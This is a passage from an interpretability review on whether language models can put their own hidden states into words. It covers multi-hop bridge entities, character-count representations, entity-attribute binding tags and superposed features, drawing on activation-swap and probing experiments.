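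The evidence is clearer in models trained from scratch on artificial facts. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) asked such models questions like "Who is the instructor of the teacher of the advisor of the instructor of [person]?" Their probes could identify all four people in the chain at the last token, each out of 100 possibilities, and earlier people appeared in shallower layers. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that in a model trained on two-hop questions, the logit lens shows the bridge clearly by layer 5. So transformers can represent a bridge explicitly, although models trained on little besides chains of facts may do so more distinctly than general ones.

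### Swapping the spider for an ant

If a model uses the intermediate entity to reach its answer, changing that entity should change the answer. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee's group tested this on the spider question by swapping the J-lens vectors for "spider" and "ant" at every token. The model's top answer changed from 8 to 6.

They repeated the experiment on 50 two-hop questions, each time with a random alternative from the same category. The answer that fitted the alternative became the model's first choice in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

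Such a swap could change the answer even if the model never used the animal. Spiders and the number eight often occur together in text, so the vector for "spider" might contain a little of the vector for "8", and the vector for "ant" a little of "6". The swap would then insert the new answer directly.

Swapping the intermediate concept might change the answer only because the inserted vector already carries the new answer. To rule this out, the researchers compared swaps of the intermediate concept with swaps of the answer itself, applying each over different ranges of layers. If the animal's vector carried a "6", swapping it in should take effect at the same depth as inserting "6" directly. In Sonnet 4.5's successful trials, the intermediate swap took effect earlier, by a median of about 17 percent, so the model was using the animal before it had worked out the number of legs. The same group's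 swaps between countries also support this, since a single vector would otherwise have to carry a capital, a language and other answers at once.

*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) gives independent support. An attribution graph shows which internal features influenced one another and the output on a particular prompt. For questions about capitals that depended on an unstated US state or country, an automated pipeline found a group of features representing that state or country in 97 of 100 graphs. Suppressing those features made the correct answer less likely and amplifying them made it more likely, even on questions the model had originally got wrong.

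### Which part of the bridge does the work

The swaps show that J-lens vectors affect the answer, but another representation of the spider might affect it just as much. Gurnee's group therefore built a probe for each intermediate concept without using the lens. For each concept, they collected prompts that implied it through different clues and asked different questions about it. They averaged the model's states over those prompts and subtracted the average over all concepts. They then split each probe into its J-space component (the part that a few J-lens vectors can rebuild) and the remainder. The J-space component typically explained 10% to 15% of the probe's variance.

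| What the researchers swapped, on 90 two-hop questions | Answer changed to fit the new bridge |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 60% |
| J-space component of the probe | 61% |
| Remainder of the probe | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space held at its original values | 6% |

The small component therefore produces most of the effect. The remainder contributes more here than it did when the model only had to name a sport, but most of its contribution again disappears when the researchers hold the J-space fixed.

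In that control, holding the J-space at its original values keeps the old bridge active there, so the later layers receive one country from the J-space and a different one from the remainder. The 6% figure indicates that the J-space usually has the stronger effect when the two conflict, but the remainder may still contribute when they agree, as they normally do.

This is somewhat encouraging for self-decoding. If the part of the state that drives the answer is also the part the model can most easily put into words, then a description that names the bridge entity is likely to name something that affects the answer. But the experiments didn't test what a verbalizer would write.

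The same swap could show whether a verbalizer reads the entity from the hidden state or infers it from other clues. Researchers would replace "spider" with "ant" inside the model, save the state at "webs", and have a verbalizer describe it. The state would presumably still indicate that the animal spins webs. A verbalizer that relied on this clue would output "spider", whereas one that read the entity would output "ant", which can't be inferred from the clue. The researchers would have to make the swap well before the layer where they save the state. Otherwise, they might only show that the verbalizer can recognise a vector for "ant" they had just inserted.

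### Bridges that the model no longer needs

A description can also name a real intermediate entity at a token where the model does not use it. Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, tested the open model Qwen2.5-7B on questions of the form "The capital of the country where the city of X is located is". Replacing the whole state at the last token of the city's name with the state from a question about another city gave the other question's answer in 85% of 1,038 pairs. Replacing only the directions that represent the country gave that answer more often than replacing random directions, by 79 percentage points.

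At the last token of the question, a probe could identify the country with 92% to 100% accuracy from layer 12 onward. Yet in Merin's test at that token, replacing either the country's directions or the whole state had no effect on the answer, so the country information there seems to have been an unused leftover. A verbalizer that named the country from this state would describe the state's contents correctly, but its description would not explain how the model was reaching its answer.

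This fits poorly with the route Biran and colleagues propose, in which information about the bridge travels to the last token and the model completes the second hop there. They tested that route partly by blocking the last token from attending to the end of the first hop, for seven layers at a time. Using this method and two kinds of readout, they detected information passing between the tokens in 78% to 97% of correctly answered questions. However, they counted a question if any one of the three methods gave a positive result, and a readout alone can't show whether the model is using the bridge or the bridge is just left over from earlier processing. Merin's result comes from one model and one form of question, so other questions may well follow the route Biran and colleagues describe.

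Longer chains raise a similar problem. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used Patchscopes on questions with up to four hops. If a model works through a chain one link at a time, its bridges should become decodable before its answer. That held for two-hop questions, but on four-hop questions Llama 3 8B's final answer tended to become decodable at an earlier layer than even the first bridge. Descriptions of early states are noisy and can name the right entity by chance, but the order stayed the same after Liu and colleagues filtered out doubtful descriptions.

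They conclude that models recall several related facts at once, with varying strength, and that later attention layers select from them. On this account, a verbalizer might correctly name every person in a chain even though the model never used one to find the next. A reader could easily mistake this list of what the model had recalled for a sequence of steps.

### From named bridges to nameless ones

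These experiments are strong evidence that a model's hidden states can represent an entity the text never mentions, and that this representation can help determine the answer. Self-decoding often produces the entity's name, though the decoding model may be supplying some of the names itself rather than getting them from the hidden states.

These results give much less support to the claim that self-decoding can describe states no word names, because the bridge entities were nearly ideal candidates for naming. Biran and colleagues deliberately chose theirs from the Wikidata entities with the most recorded statements, so they were among the best documented things in the world. Pepper and colleagues trained their adapter to name encyclopaedia topics. People who accept the claim and careful sceptics would both have predicted success.

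The intermediate entity in a two-step question may also have no name. For example, the answer to "The large city nearest the point halfway between Paris and Vienna is" is Stuttgart. A model that solved this by geography would have to represent a location that has no common name but can be described exactly by a phrase or a pair of coordinates. Because a verbalizer could get "halfway between Paris and Vienna" from the question itself, researchers would need to intervene as in the character-count case, moving the represented location a few hundred kilometres while leaving the text unchanged. They would first have to show that the model represents the halfway point at all, since it might just guess a well-known city in southern Germany.

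## Position, syntax and the binding of entities to attributes

Unlike a bridge entity, much of what a model tracks as it reads is not something people talk about. Examples are how far it has got into a line, what kind of word the grammar calls for next, and which of two people lives in which country. The model needs this information constantly but hardly ever has to mention it, so training gives it little practice in describing these states. They are the hardest case for self-decoding, but also a fair test, because researchers have worked out what some of them represent without relying on anyone's description.

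### Line length as a position on a curve

Gurnee and colleagues found that as Claude 3.5 Haiku's running count of the characters in a line grows, the hidden state moves along a curve that bends through a small number of dimensions. Nearby counts therefore have similar states, and distant counts have clearly different ones. The simplest alternative would be to store the count, $c$, as a length along one direction, $c\,u$. But then any weighted sum of the state's numbers would rise or fall steadily with $c$, and it would be hard for later layers to respond to one range of counts and not to the rest. A separate direction for every count would solve that problem but would need one dimension per count.

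Sparse autoencoder features divide this curve into overlapping stretches. Each feature is active over a range of counts, most strongly near the middle of its range, so that roughly

$$h(c) \approx \sum_k r_k(c)\,d_k$$

where $d_k$ is the direction of feature $k$ and $r_k(c)$ is its activity at count $c$. At 43 characters, for instance, a feature that peaks at 40 and another that peaks at 50 might both be active, and their relative strengths would fix the count. The researchers compare these features to place cells, the neurons in an animal's brain that fire when it is in a particular spot.

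A feature of this kind can be described, for example as "roughly 35 to 45 characters into the line", but the description is easy to miss. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, a follow-up by T-Tech, found position features with the same hill shape in open models and compared them with automatically generated labels. The labels often missed what the features do in counting, presumably because automatic labelling looks for what the passages that activate a feature have in common. Here the words share only their distance from a line break, which is hard to notice by reading.

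### The same count with and without a question

The model can turn the count into a word when it has to. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes an experiment on eleven short passages that shows when this happens. Sometimes the model had to continue the text with correct line breaks. Sometimes it had to state the character count, and sometimes it had to give only the first letter of that number. The researchers looked for numbers among the top three tokens of the J-lens readout. They also swapped the J-lens vectors for counts in the forties with the corresponding ones in the sixties, at every token. One passage gave these results:

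| Task | Numbers in the J-lens readout | Normal output | Output after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the text | None | Line break in about the right place | Line break in the same place |
| State the count | At 20 tokens | 46 | 65 |
| Give the count's first letter | At more than 20 tokens | F | S |

The pattern held across the eleven passages, and the model did all three tasks correctly nearly every time. Although the model never writes a number in the first-letter task, numbers were most common there because it has to keep the count while it works out the spelling. The swaps were a little imprecise, since the counterpart of 46 is 66, not 65, and "S" would also fit a count in the seventies. Still, the answers clearly followed the swapped numbers, while the line breaks did not.

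The unchanged line break is weaker evidence than it looks, because exchanging a state's coordinates along two J-lens vectors does almost nothing if both are close to zero. The result therefore adds little to the finding that the numbers were absent. The earlier swap of "Spanish" for "French" is more informative, because "Spanish" appeared in the readout while the model continued the text, yet the continuation stayed in Spanish after the swap.

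It is also unclear whether the number in the model's answer comes from the curve. The evidence for the curve comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku, but the J-lens study mainly used Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a related trial, the researchers told the model to count the characters in each line silently. At the end of a 40-character line, the readout moved from "lines" and "length" in earlier layers to "forty" in later ones, with 39, 41 and 43 also present. Near misses like these are to be expected if the model reads the number off a curve on which 39 and 41 lie on either side of 40, but a model that estimated the length afresh from the text would make them too.

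To help settle this, researchers could move the state along the curve while the prompt asks for the count. If the reported number and the line break shifted by the same amount, they would almost certainly have a common source. The J-lens swaps can't show this because they change the number after the model has produced it.

This is partly encouraging for self-decoding. The model can evidently express the character count, even though sentences about being 46 characters into a line are rare, which suggested that an untrained reader couldn't. But it seems to do so only when the prompt calls for a number.

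### Grammatical labels on request

The same is true of grammar. The researchers gave the model one of two questions, followed by the same short passage. One question asked for the next word, which the model can get right only if it is sensitive to some property of the text, such as the tense or part of speech that the syntax requires. The other asked the model to name that property.

One passage led up to an adjective. When the model had to supply the next word, it wrote "unacceptable", and neither "adjective" nor "adj" appeared in the readout anywhere in the passage. When asked for the next word's part of speech, the model answered "adjective", and related tokens appeared at three places in the passage. For a passage set in the past, the word "past" appeared when the model had to say when the events took place, but never when it only had to continue the text. The continuations fit the grammar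 in every case, so the model must have represented the relevant property somehow in both tasks.

A label in a readout is good evidence only if it appears more often than the wrong labels. The phrase "part of speech" might well bring up "noun" and "verb" along with "adjective", and the researchers found elsewhere that mentioning a concept can raise it almost as much as an instruction to think about it. This doesn't affect the main comparison, because the model chose a correct adjective without the label, so it doesn't normally make that choice using a representation of the word "adjective" that the J-lens can detect.

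The finding also fits the earlier result that features for syntax and bookkeeping mostly lie outside the J-space.

### Descriptions that the question helps to write

A description can be true of the model and still mislead a researcher about the state they wanted to understand. Suppose a researcher asks the model how long a line is, saves a hidden state while the model prepares its answer, and gets the description "about 46 characters". The description may be accurate, but the state contains that number because the researcher asked for it. In an ordinary run, the model would use the count in some other form to break the line.

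In most self-decoding, the researcher saves a state from an ordinary run and then asks about it in the describing run, so the question can't change the state. The question can still produce the label, because the describing run may carry out the same conversion as a model that has to report the count. For line length, that conversion is arguably what the researcher wants, since it translates a position on a curve into English. But it is hard to distinguish this translation from an answer that the describing run works out from other information in the state, such as the words in the line.

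*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) makes a general version of this complaint. When a verbalizer receives a state and a question together, it reads the state and answers the question in one process, which makes it hard to separate the information in the state from the verbalizer's prior knowledge. The paper proposes having one model describe the state without seeing any question and a second model answer questions from that description. A person can then check whether the description supports the answer. However, the first model could still make inferences while writing the description, such as working out the length of a line from the words in it.

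NLA descriptions also come without a question, but the warm start before the main training works rather like a question fixed in advance. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that their prompt for the example summaries "deliberately leads the witness", because it tells Claude Opus 4.5 to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about". The prompt lists ten kinds of feature for inspiration, and the first is "Syntactic/structural constraints", with the example of an unclosed parenthesis that needs a closing one. It also requires the last item in each summary to describe the very end of the text and its role.

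When an NLA mentions an open bracket or an unfinished clause, it may be reproducing a pattern it learned in the warm start. The researchers report that the summaries' style of short paragraphs under bold headings persists through the later training. For example, the description of Claude Opus 4.6's state in the carrot couplet ends with a paragraph on the final token, as the prompt required. That paragraph gives the token as "rabbit" followed by a line break, but the line ends in "grab it".

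Remarks about syntax can be true even if they are habitual. Claude Opus 4.5 could see the text, so most of its comments about brackets were presumably correct, and the verbalizer could only learn to reproduce them by getting relevant information from the state. One could test this with pairs of passages that differ only in whether an early bracket has been closed. If the descriptions mention an open bracket equally often for both, the remark is just a stylistic habit. If they mention it mainly when the bracket is open, the verbalizer has learned to get relevant information from the state, though this may be information about the recent words rather than the model's own record of the bracket.

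The descriptions can also convey syntax without discussing it, because they sometimes quote sentences from the text word for word. Half a quoted sentence gives the reconstructor enough information about the grammar.

None of the ten kinds of feature concerns line length or which attribute belongs to which person, so an NLA's verbalizer would have to start mentioning these during the later training, without examples. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also note that NLAs currently give no insight into the geometry of representations, so even an accurate "43 characters into the line" would not reveal the curve.

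### Tags that link an entity to its attribute

The vectors that models use to track which entity goes with which attribute have even less content of their own than a character count, which is at least a quantity. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) studied texts in which, for example, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. To name Bob's city, the model has to connect him with Thailand from the text, because that connection isn't stored in its weights.

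Their explanation is that the model adds a tag, which they call a binding ID, to the states of each pair. Alice and France get one tag, and Bob and Thailand get another. If $e$ is an entity, $a$ an attribute and $k$ the number of the pair, the states are

$$\Gamma_E(e,k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k), \qquad \Gamma_A(a,k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k)$$

Here $f$ represents the person or country and $b$ the tag. When a question mentions Alice, the model looks for the attribute whose tag has the same $k$ as hers.

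To test this on the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model, Feng and Steinhardt averaged the difference between the states of second and first attributes over many texts. The particular countries cancel out, which leaves the difference between the two tags:

$$\Delta_A = b_A(1) - b_A(0)$$

Adding this vector to the first country's state and subtracting it from the second's should swap their tags. They did the same for the people.

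| Tags exchanged | Correct about the first person | Correct about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| The countries' tags | 0% | 3% |
| The people's tags | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |

Exchanging one set of tags made the model behave as if Alice lived in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. Accuracy stayed at 97% or above when random vectors replaced the tag differences.

The last row shows why a tag has only relational content. If a tag stood for something in its own right, changing everybody's tags should have made some difference. It made almost none, because the model's answer depends only on whether two tags match. Replace each tag $k$ with $\sigma(k)$, where $\sigma$ is any one-to-one relabelling, and the matches remain the same:

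$$\sigma(k_E) = \sigma(k_A) \iff k_E = k_A$$

A reader who has only Alice's state could therefore identify her tag and still not know where she lives. Adding a constant vector to every $f$ and subtracting it from every $b$ leaves the hidden states unchanged, so we can measure only the differences between tags' vectors, not any one tag's vector by itself.

Feng and Steinhardt found such tags in every sufficiently large model from two families, and tags from one task also worked in others. But in one question-answering task, the model linked the items in a different way.

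### Pointers that depend on the story

Models tend to assign the tags in order, with one tag for the first pair in a text and another for the second, so the tags are not entirely arbitrary. Under normal conditions, "belongs to the first pair mentioned" would be a true description of Alice's tag. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) calls such tags ordering IDs and shows what happens when one is put into a different text.

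Prakash and colleagues used stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink. Suppose the drinks in one story are beer and then coffee, and the correct answer to the question is coffee. A second story uses new drinks and reverses the order of the characters and containers, so the answer is its first drink, tea. The researchers took the model's hidden state at the colon just before the answer to the second story and inserted it at the same place in the first. They did this at each layer of Llama 3 70B, for 80 pairs of stories.

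With states from after layer 56, the model answered "tea", which is unsurprising because the state contains the answer by then. But with states from layers 34 to 52, it answered "beer", which was wrong for both stories. At those layers, the state evidently held the equivalent of "the first drink" rather than a particular drink, and the first drink in the new story was beer.

Prakash and colleagues call the mechanism a lookback. The model places two copies of a tag in different parts of the text. One copy, the address, sits next to the information that the model may need later, such as the word "beer". The other copy, the pointer, sits where the model will need that information. An attention head compares the two, with a score of the form

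$$(W_Q\,p)\cdot(W_K\,a)$$

where $p$ is the pointer, $a$ is the address, and $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the head's learned matrices. If the score is high, the head copies the information across.

This is a problem for self-decoding because a pointer works by matching an address elsewhere in the same run, and patching moves it into a run that has different addresses or none. In the Patchscopes prompt that begins with Syria, a pointer to the first item might have nothing to match, or it might match the first item in that prompt and lead the model to describe Syria. Nobody seems to have checked whether this happens, but the "beer" result and the transfer of tags between tasks make it plausible. The output would look like an ordinary confabulation, even though the pointer had worked as it does in a normal run.

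### Position, partner and direct pointer

With only two or three entity-attribute pairs, order is enough to find the right one. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied nine models with up to 72 billion parameters and found that they combine three signals when the list is longer.

In one of their examples, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In a second list, Ann comes second and loves pie, and the question is what Ann loves. The researchers took the state at the last token of the second question and inserted it into the run on the original list. If the state carries Ann's position, the model should answer "jam", the second item in the original list. If it carries her name, the model should answer "ale", which she loves in that list. If it points directly to pie, the model should answer "pie". The researchers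 call these the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms.

In lists of twenty groups, each with three linked items, position controlled the answer at the beginning and the end. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour, and the other two signals had more influence. The positional signal was also less precise there. Many of the answers that none of the mechanisms predicted were items close to the correct position, as though the state represented "around the tenth" rather than "the tenth", and the most faithful description of such a state would be similarly vague.

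These signals should differ in how easy they are to describe. The lexical signal is about Ann, and a verbalizer might well name her. The positional signal needs a phrase such as "the second person in the list". The reflexive signal looks easiest because it identifies the word "pie", but Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out that it fails if the word is missing from the text that receives it. It can therefore fail to produce "pie" in a description prompt that doesn't contain the word, though a trained verbalizer could perhaps learn to recover it.

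### Reporting who goes with what

Some links may be easy to report without describing a tag. When a model processes "Ann loves pie", attention can copy information about Ann into the state for "pie". A verbalizer could then use both items to describe that state as the pie that Ann loves. Chen and colleagues' test with the open door may have worked this way. Attention only carries information from earlier words to later ones, so the state for "Ann" can't contain information about the pie, and any mention of pie in a description of that state would be a guess.

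A description that only lists a state's contents, as a J-lens readout does, can lose the links between entities and their attributes, even when the state contains everything that matters. *Slot Machines* (Bogdan and Lindsey, 2026) found a case in which these links are especially easy to lose. Bogdan and Lindsey gave the open model Qwen3-32B 10,000 prompts, each describing eight characters, with a trait such as patience or bravery that the description implied but did not state. They then trained probes on the states at the ends of sentences.

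Each state held the current character's trait and also, quite clearly, the previous character's. The model stored the two in different formats: the directions that represented "patient" for the current character were almost unrelated to those for the previous one, with a correlation of 0.11 between the probes' weights. So if a text describes George as patient and then Mark as brave, a state from Mark's description represents both traits, and only their formats distinguish Mark's trait from George's. A verbalizer that reported "patient, brave" would name the right traits but leave out which person had each.

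The model can use the second format only for some purposes. It helps to answer who came after a given character and whether two neighbours have conflicting traits. But when asked whether anyone in the story is tall, or what the tall person's name is, the model relied on the states in that person's description, even though the states in the next person's description also contained the answer. Untrained self-decoding resembles these last two questions, so it would probably report the current character's trait and miss the previous one's, while a linear probe would find both. If so, this would be a clear example of a state that is easy to describe in English but that the model can't describe without training.

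Bogdan and Lindsey found a related weakness in models' behaviour. They gave various models the text "Alice prepares, and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares, and Alice consumes drinks" and asked what Bob prepares. The sentences push the model to store two links at a single token. Most models struggled, including GPT-4o and Qwen3-235B, but Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro succeeded. The newer models may store such links in better ways, so results on how well Qwen or Llama can describe these links might not apply to newer models.

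No published study seems to have isolated a binding tag and asked a model to describe it. Li and colleagues explain that Patchscopes and SelfIE insert only one token's state, so an oracle that accepts several states at once would have a better chance of describing the tag. Researchers could give it the states for Alice, Bob, France and Thailand and ask who lives where, first with the original tags and then with the countries' tags swapped by Feng and Steinhardt's method.

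An oracle that recovers the text and answers from it would still place Alice in France, because the words haven't changed. If it now placed her in Thailand, it would have to be using the tags. Exchanging the people's tags as well should then restore the original answer. That would be evidence that the first exchange hadn't simply disrupted the oracle, since a second disruption would be unlikely to correct the answer.

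## Hidden states that mix several features

In *Slot Machines*, the state at the end of Mark's description represented both Mark's bravery and George's patience, so no single word would have described it fully. Most hidden states probably mix features too. A model has far more features to represent than its states have dimensions, so it stores them as overlapping directions in the same vector. This is called superposition, and it makes each state a weighted sum of the active features.

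Take a toy model whose states have only two numbers, with a direction of length one for each of three countries:

$$\text{France} = (1,\,0), \qquad \text{Germany} = (0,\,1), \qquad \text{Luxembourg} = (0.6,\,0.8)$$

Suppose a text activates France with weight 3 and Germany with weight 4. The state is then

$$h = 3\,(1,0) + 4\,(0,1) = (3,\,4)$$

A description could list both parts ("France and Germany"), name only the stronger one ("Germany"), or name a blend that the model never activated ("Luxembourg"). The blend fits because the state $(3,4)$ is exactly 5 times Luxembourg's direction, $(0.6,\,0.8)$. Scoring each country by the dot product of its direction with the state gives France 3, Germany 4 and Luxembourg 5, so a ranked readout would put the wrong country first. A method that uses the fewest directions possible, as the J-space decomposition does, would also choose Luxembourg, since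 that direction alone rebuilds the state.

In this extreme case, the model's later layers receive the same two numbers and can't distinguish the two meanings either, so it would be odd to call "Luxembourg" a mistake. Real states have thousands of dimensions, so an exact coincidence is unlikely. But the directions for related concepts overlap, so the sum of two can come close to a third. The later layers may then distinguish the sum from the third direction even when a verbalizer can't.

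### Describing one feature at a time

Kharlapenko, neverix and colleagues (2024) ran an early test on single features rather than mixtures. In *Self-explaining SAE features*, they had the open model Gemma 2B describe individual directions from sparse autoencoders without any training. They asked the model for the meaning of the word "X" and replaced the hidden state at "X" with the feature's direction, scaled to a chosen strength.

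The result depended heavily on the strength of the inserted feature. If it was too low, the model gave explanations that contradicted each other, and if it was too high, the model described X only as a word or phrase that refers to something. The best strength also differed between features. To choose it automatically, the researchers combined two measures: how closely the model's state at the end of the prompt resembled the inserted feature, and how uncertain the model's prediction was for the first word of its answer.

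The researchers generated 32 self-explanations per feature at different strengths and dropped the features that scored poorly on resemblance. A larger model judged that the self-explanations agreed with existing labels for about half of the remaining features. The researchers checked 100 of the disagreements by hand. When they accepted an explanation of a concept in place of the exact word, only the self-explanation was right in 33 cases and only the label in 9. Under a stricter standard, the counts were 20 and 21. The labels were a weak benchmark because GPT-3.5 had written them from a few examples. The manual check also relied on the researchers' own judgement of what each feature meant.

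Sensitivity to strength creates another problem for mixtures. Suppose a model can describe one feature only at strengths of 30 to 50 and another only at 80 to 100. Multiplying a state by a number strengthens all its parts by the same factor, so if the state contains equal amounts of the two features, no multiplier makes both describable. The model may then name whichever feature is within its working range, even if another feature makes up more of the state. Pepper and colleagues report that most vectors have narrow working ranges in untrained self-decoding, so this could affect many states.

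### Adding two known features

Researchers who build a mixture themselves know exactly what went into it. *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) took this approach with a verbalizer trained on about 48,000 labelled features of Gemma 3 27B. On single features held out of training, the verbalizer's descriptions matched the reference labels 52% to 81% of the time, depending on the test set, compared with under 3% for the untrained model. The lenient judge accepted descriptions that were broader or narrower than the reference.

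They then added two directions together, each at half the usual strength, and asked for one description.

| Features in the sum | Description of the sum |
|---|---|
| "exhaustion and fatigue", "deadlines and timeframes" | "deadlines and exhaustion" |
| "river names and descriptions", "overflowing" | "river overflow" |
| "love and enthusiasm", "coffee and its contexts" | "love of coffee" |

All three descriptions mention both parts, so the verbalizer can do more than name the stronger one. "Deadlines and exhaustion" only lists the parts. The other two also state a relation between the parts, which can't have come from the vector because addition has no order or grammar. A sum of love and coffee would fit a couple who met in a café just as well as a person who loves coffee, and the verbalizer produced the more familiar combination.

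In a state that the model computed itself, another feature might represent that coffee is what somebody loves, and "love of coffee" would then be a correct description. But the verbalizer would use the same words if that feature were missing, so a reader couldn't tell whether the relation came from the state or from the verbalizer.

In an informal example of a more complete blend, a reader who commented on *Self-explaining SAE features* averaged Gemma's features for "France" and "capital cities". The model described Paris, though sometimes other capitals or towns. The average didn't include a feature for Paris, so the model must have inferred it while generating the description, as it can infer New York from "United States". If the original text had discussed French cheese and the capital cities of Asia, "Paris" would have described something that wasn't in the text.

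Meng and colleagues present selected examples without a success rate, and they tested only equal weights. Their verbalizer also writes at most 15 tokens, which rules out a long list. A useful test would vary the weights from 50:50 to 95:5 and record when the smaller part disappears from the description. They also reversed the sign of single directions, which changed the description from "lessons learned" to "lesson plan". The verbalizer still produced a sensible phrase, but it is unclear what the right description would have been, because a standard sparse autoencoder doesn't use the reverse of a direction to mean its opposite.

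Work on steering, in which researchers add vectors to a model's states to change its behaviour, shows how parts can get lost in a sum. *ORBIT* (2026) reports that vectors for different traits vary in length, so the longer ones can dominate, and that the dominant trait changes with depth. Directions can also cancel. At one layer, the vectors for a concise tone and an expert tone had a cosine similarity of −0.45, while those for a casual and an empathetic tone had a similarity of 0.46. If $u$ and $v$ are two such vectors, rescaled to length one, the score of either in their sum is

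$$u \cdot (u+v) = 1 + \cos(u,v)$$

This gives 0.55 for concise and expert, and 1.46 for casual and empathetic. A description could therefore omit the concise tone even though that tone's vector was as long as any other. These measurements cover only the vectors, not descriptions of them.

Indirect evidence suggests that trained readers also describe more than the strongest feature in natural states. Li and colleagues trained a Llama model that described whole states better than a baseline that copied the label of the most similar training feature. Copying that label is close to naming the strongest feature. We can't tell from the scores whether the model was more accurate because it listed more features or because it blended them well.

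An activation oracle doesn't have to interpret the summed vector if someone separates it into parts first. Karvonen and colleagues' oracle can take each part, such as a sparse autoencoder feature, at its own placeholder token. But it discards the vectors' lengths, so it would lose the weights of 3 and 4 in the toy example, and France and Germany would look equally strong.

### Blending two countries

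In the toy example, the mixture stays a mixture. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* includes an experiment on how a real model processes one. Gurnee's group took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" and filled the gap with a blend of the input embeddings for two countries, $A$ and $B$:

$$e(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\,e_B + \alpha\,e_A$$

They used 16 pairs of countries in 40 sentences and varied $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. At every layer, they measured how far the state had moved along the line from its value for pure $B$ to its value for pure $A$:

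$$s(\alpha) = \frac{(h_\alpha - h_0)\cdot(h_1 - h_0)}{\lVert h_1 - h_0\rVert^2}$$

This share is 0 for pure $B$ and 1 for pure $A$, and calculating it doesn't involve the J-lens. In the early layers, the share rose smoothly and roughly in proportion to $\alpha$. From about 38% of the way through the model onward, the state was close to one country or the other and switched abruptly between them at some threshold of $\alpha$.

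The researchers measured the sharpness of the switch by how much $\alpha$ had to change for the share to go from 10% to 90%. A proportional response would need a change of 0.8. The measured change fell steeply between layers 21 and 42 (on a scale where 100 is the full depth), and it fell at earlier layers in the part of the state that lies along the two countries' J-lens vectors than in the part outside the J-space.

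For blends that were evenly balanced on average, the share in the early layers was near 0.5 in most individual sentences. By about halfway through the model, the J-space part was near 0 or 1 in most sentences, while many of the remainders were still in between. In later layers, both parts had settled. The same blend could settle on different countries in different sentences.

The J-lens readout fits this pattern. It began to show the country after the first few layers for unambiguous inputs, but not until about layer 38 for the most ambiguous ones. So this kind of mixture largely resolves by the time the model can put it into words. A verbalizer that describes a state from layer 60 as "France" may be entirely right about that state, but its description won't show that the state at layer 15 was half Germany.

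Saving the earlier state may not help. SelfIE inserts the state at an early layer, so most of the describing run's layers still process it. If those layers treat the blend as the original layers did, they will reduce it to one country before the model writes anything. They might settle on the other country, because the describing prompt gives a different context from the original sentence. The description would then confidently name a single country, but not the one the original run settled on. Nobody seems to have tested this, but the experiment could easily be extended by saving the blended states from several layers, having a verbalizer describe each one, and comparing the descriptions with the country from the original run.

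The result may not apply to every mixture. No ordinary text gives a model half of one country's embedding and half of another's, and the sentence has room for only one of the two countries. An ambiguous name such as "Jordan", which could be a country or a basketball player, would be a more natural test. The measurement also covers only the line between two states. If the model had a separate direction for "this word is unclear", the share could be near 1 even though the state still represented the ambiguity.

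### How many concepts appear at once

Some mixtures persist into the layers where the model can verbalize. Gurnee's group estimated how many J-lens vectors are active in a state by adding them to a reconstruction one at a time, stopping when the next vector improved it by less than a random direction would. They call the resulting count the occupancy. It was near zero in the first third of the model and had a median of about 25 through the middle layers, though it varied with the context.

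An occupancy of 25 may correspond to fewer than 25 separate ideas, because several vectors may together represent one. To better estimate the capacity, the researchers gave the model comma-separated lists of 80 words. At each comma, they counted a word as present if it reached the top 25 of the J-lens readout at any middle or later layer.

When the words were unrelated, only about six of the words read so far were present at any point, and the number stayed flat as the list went on. At a single layer, it was one or two. When the words came from one category, nearly the whole family of 80 was present after the first few items, including words that the model had not read yet. (No single layer's top 25 can contain 80 words, so this result depends on pooling across layers.)

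The readout suggests that the model was representing the category. After "shark" alone, it contained "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean". After eight animals, animal words dominated it, whether or not they had appeared in the list. When the list then switched to colours, most of the animal words disappeared after a single colour. But while the list stayed within one category, words remained in the readout long after the model had read them.

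"A list of animals" describes a state like this better than an inventory of its strongest parts would. The inventory would include "whale", which appears in the readout but not in the text. This might help explain why the false details in Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' descriptions tend to fit the theme. If a model represents a theme partly through its typical members, a verbalizer could name one that is active in the state but missing from the text. This is only a guess, since the word-list experiment didn't involve a verbalizer.

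A hidden state can also hold unrelated themes at once. In another experiment, the model was told to concentrate on citrus fruits and farm animals while copying a sentence about a painting. At one token, fruit and animal words alternated in the readout. Across many tokens, when one theme was in the top ten, the other was too 46% of the time. The figure was 53% in a control that measured the second theme in a separate prompt, so holding one theme had little effect on the other. The task didn't require a choice between fruits and animals, whereas the single gap in the earlier sentence required a choice of country. An accurate description of such a state would list the themes separately, because "a farm with orange trees" would describe a combination that the state doesn't contain.

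### Mixtures of named parts and features without names

The parts of these mixtures all have ordinary names. Describing the mixtures is difficult because there are several parts, or because their relation is unclear, and a long enough sentence could in principle solve both problems. A single feature with no name is a different case, though descriptions of the two can look much the same.

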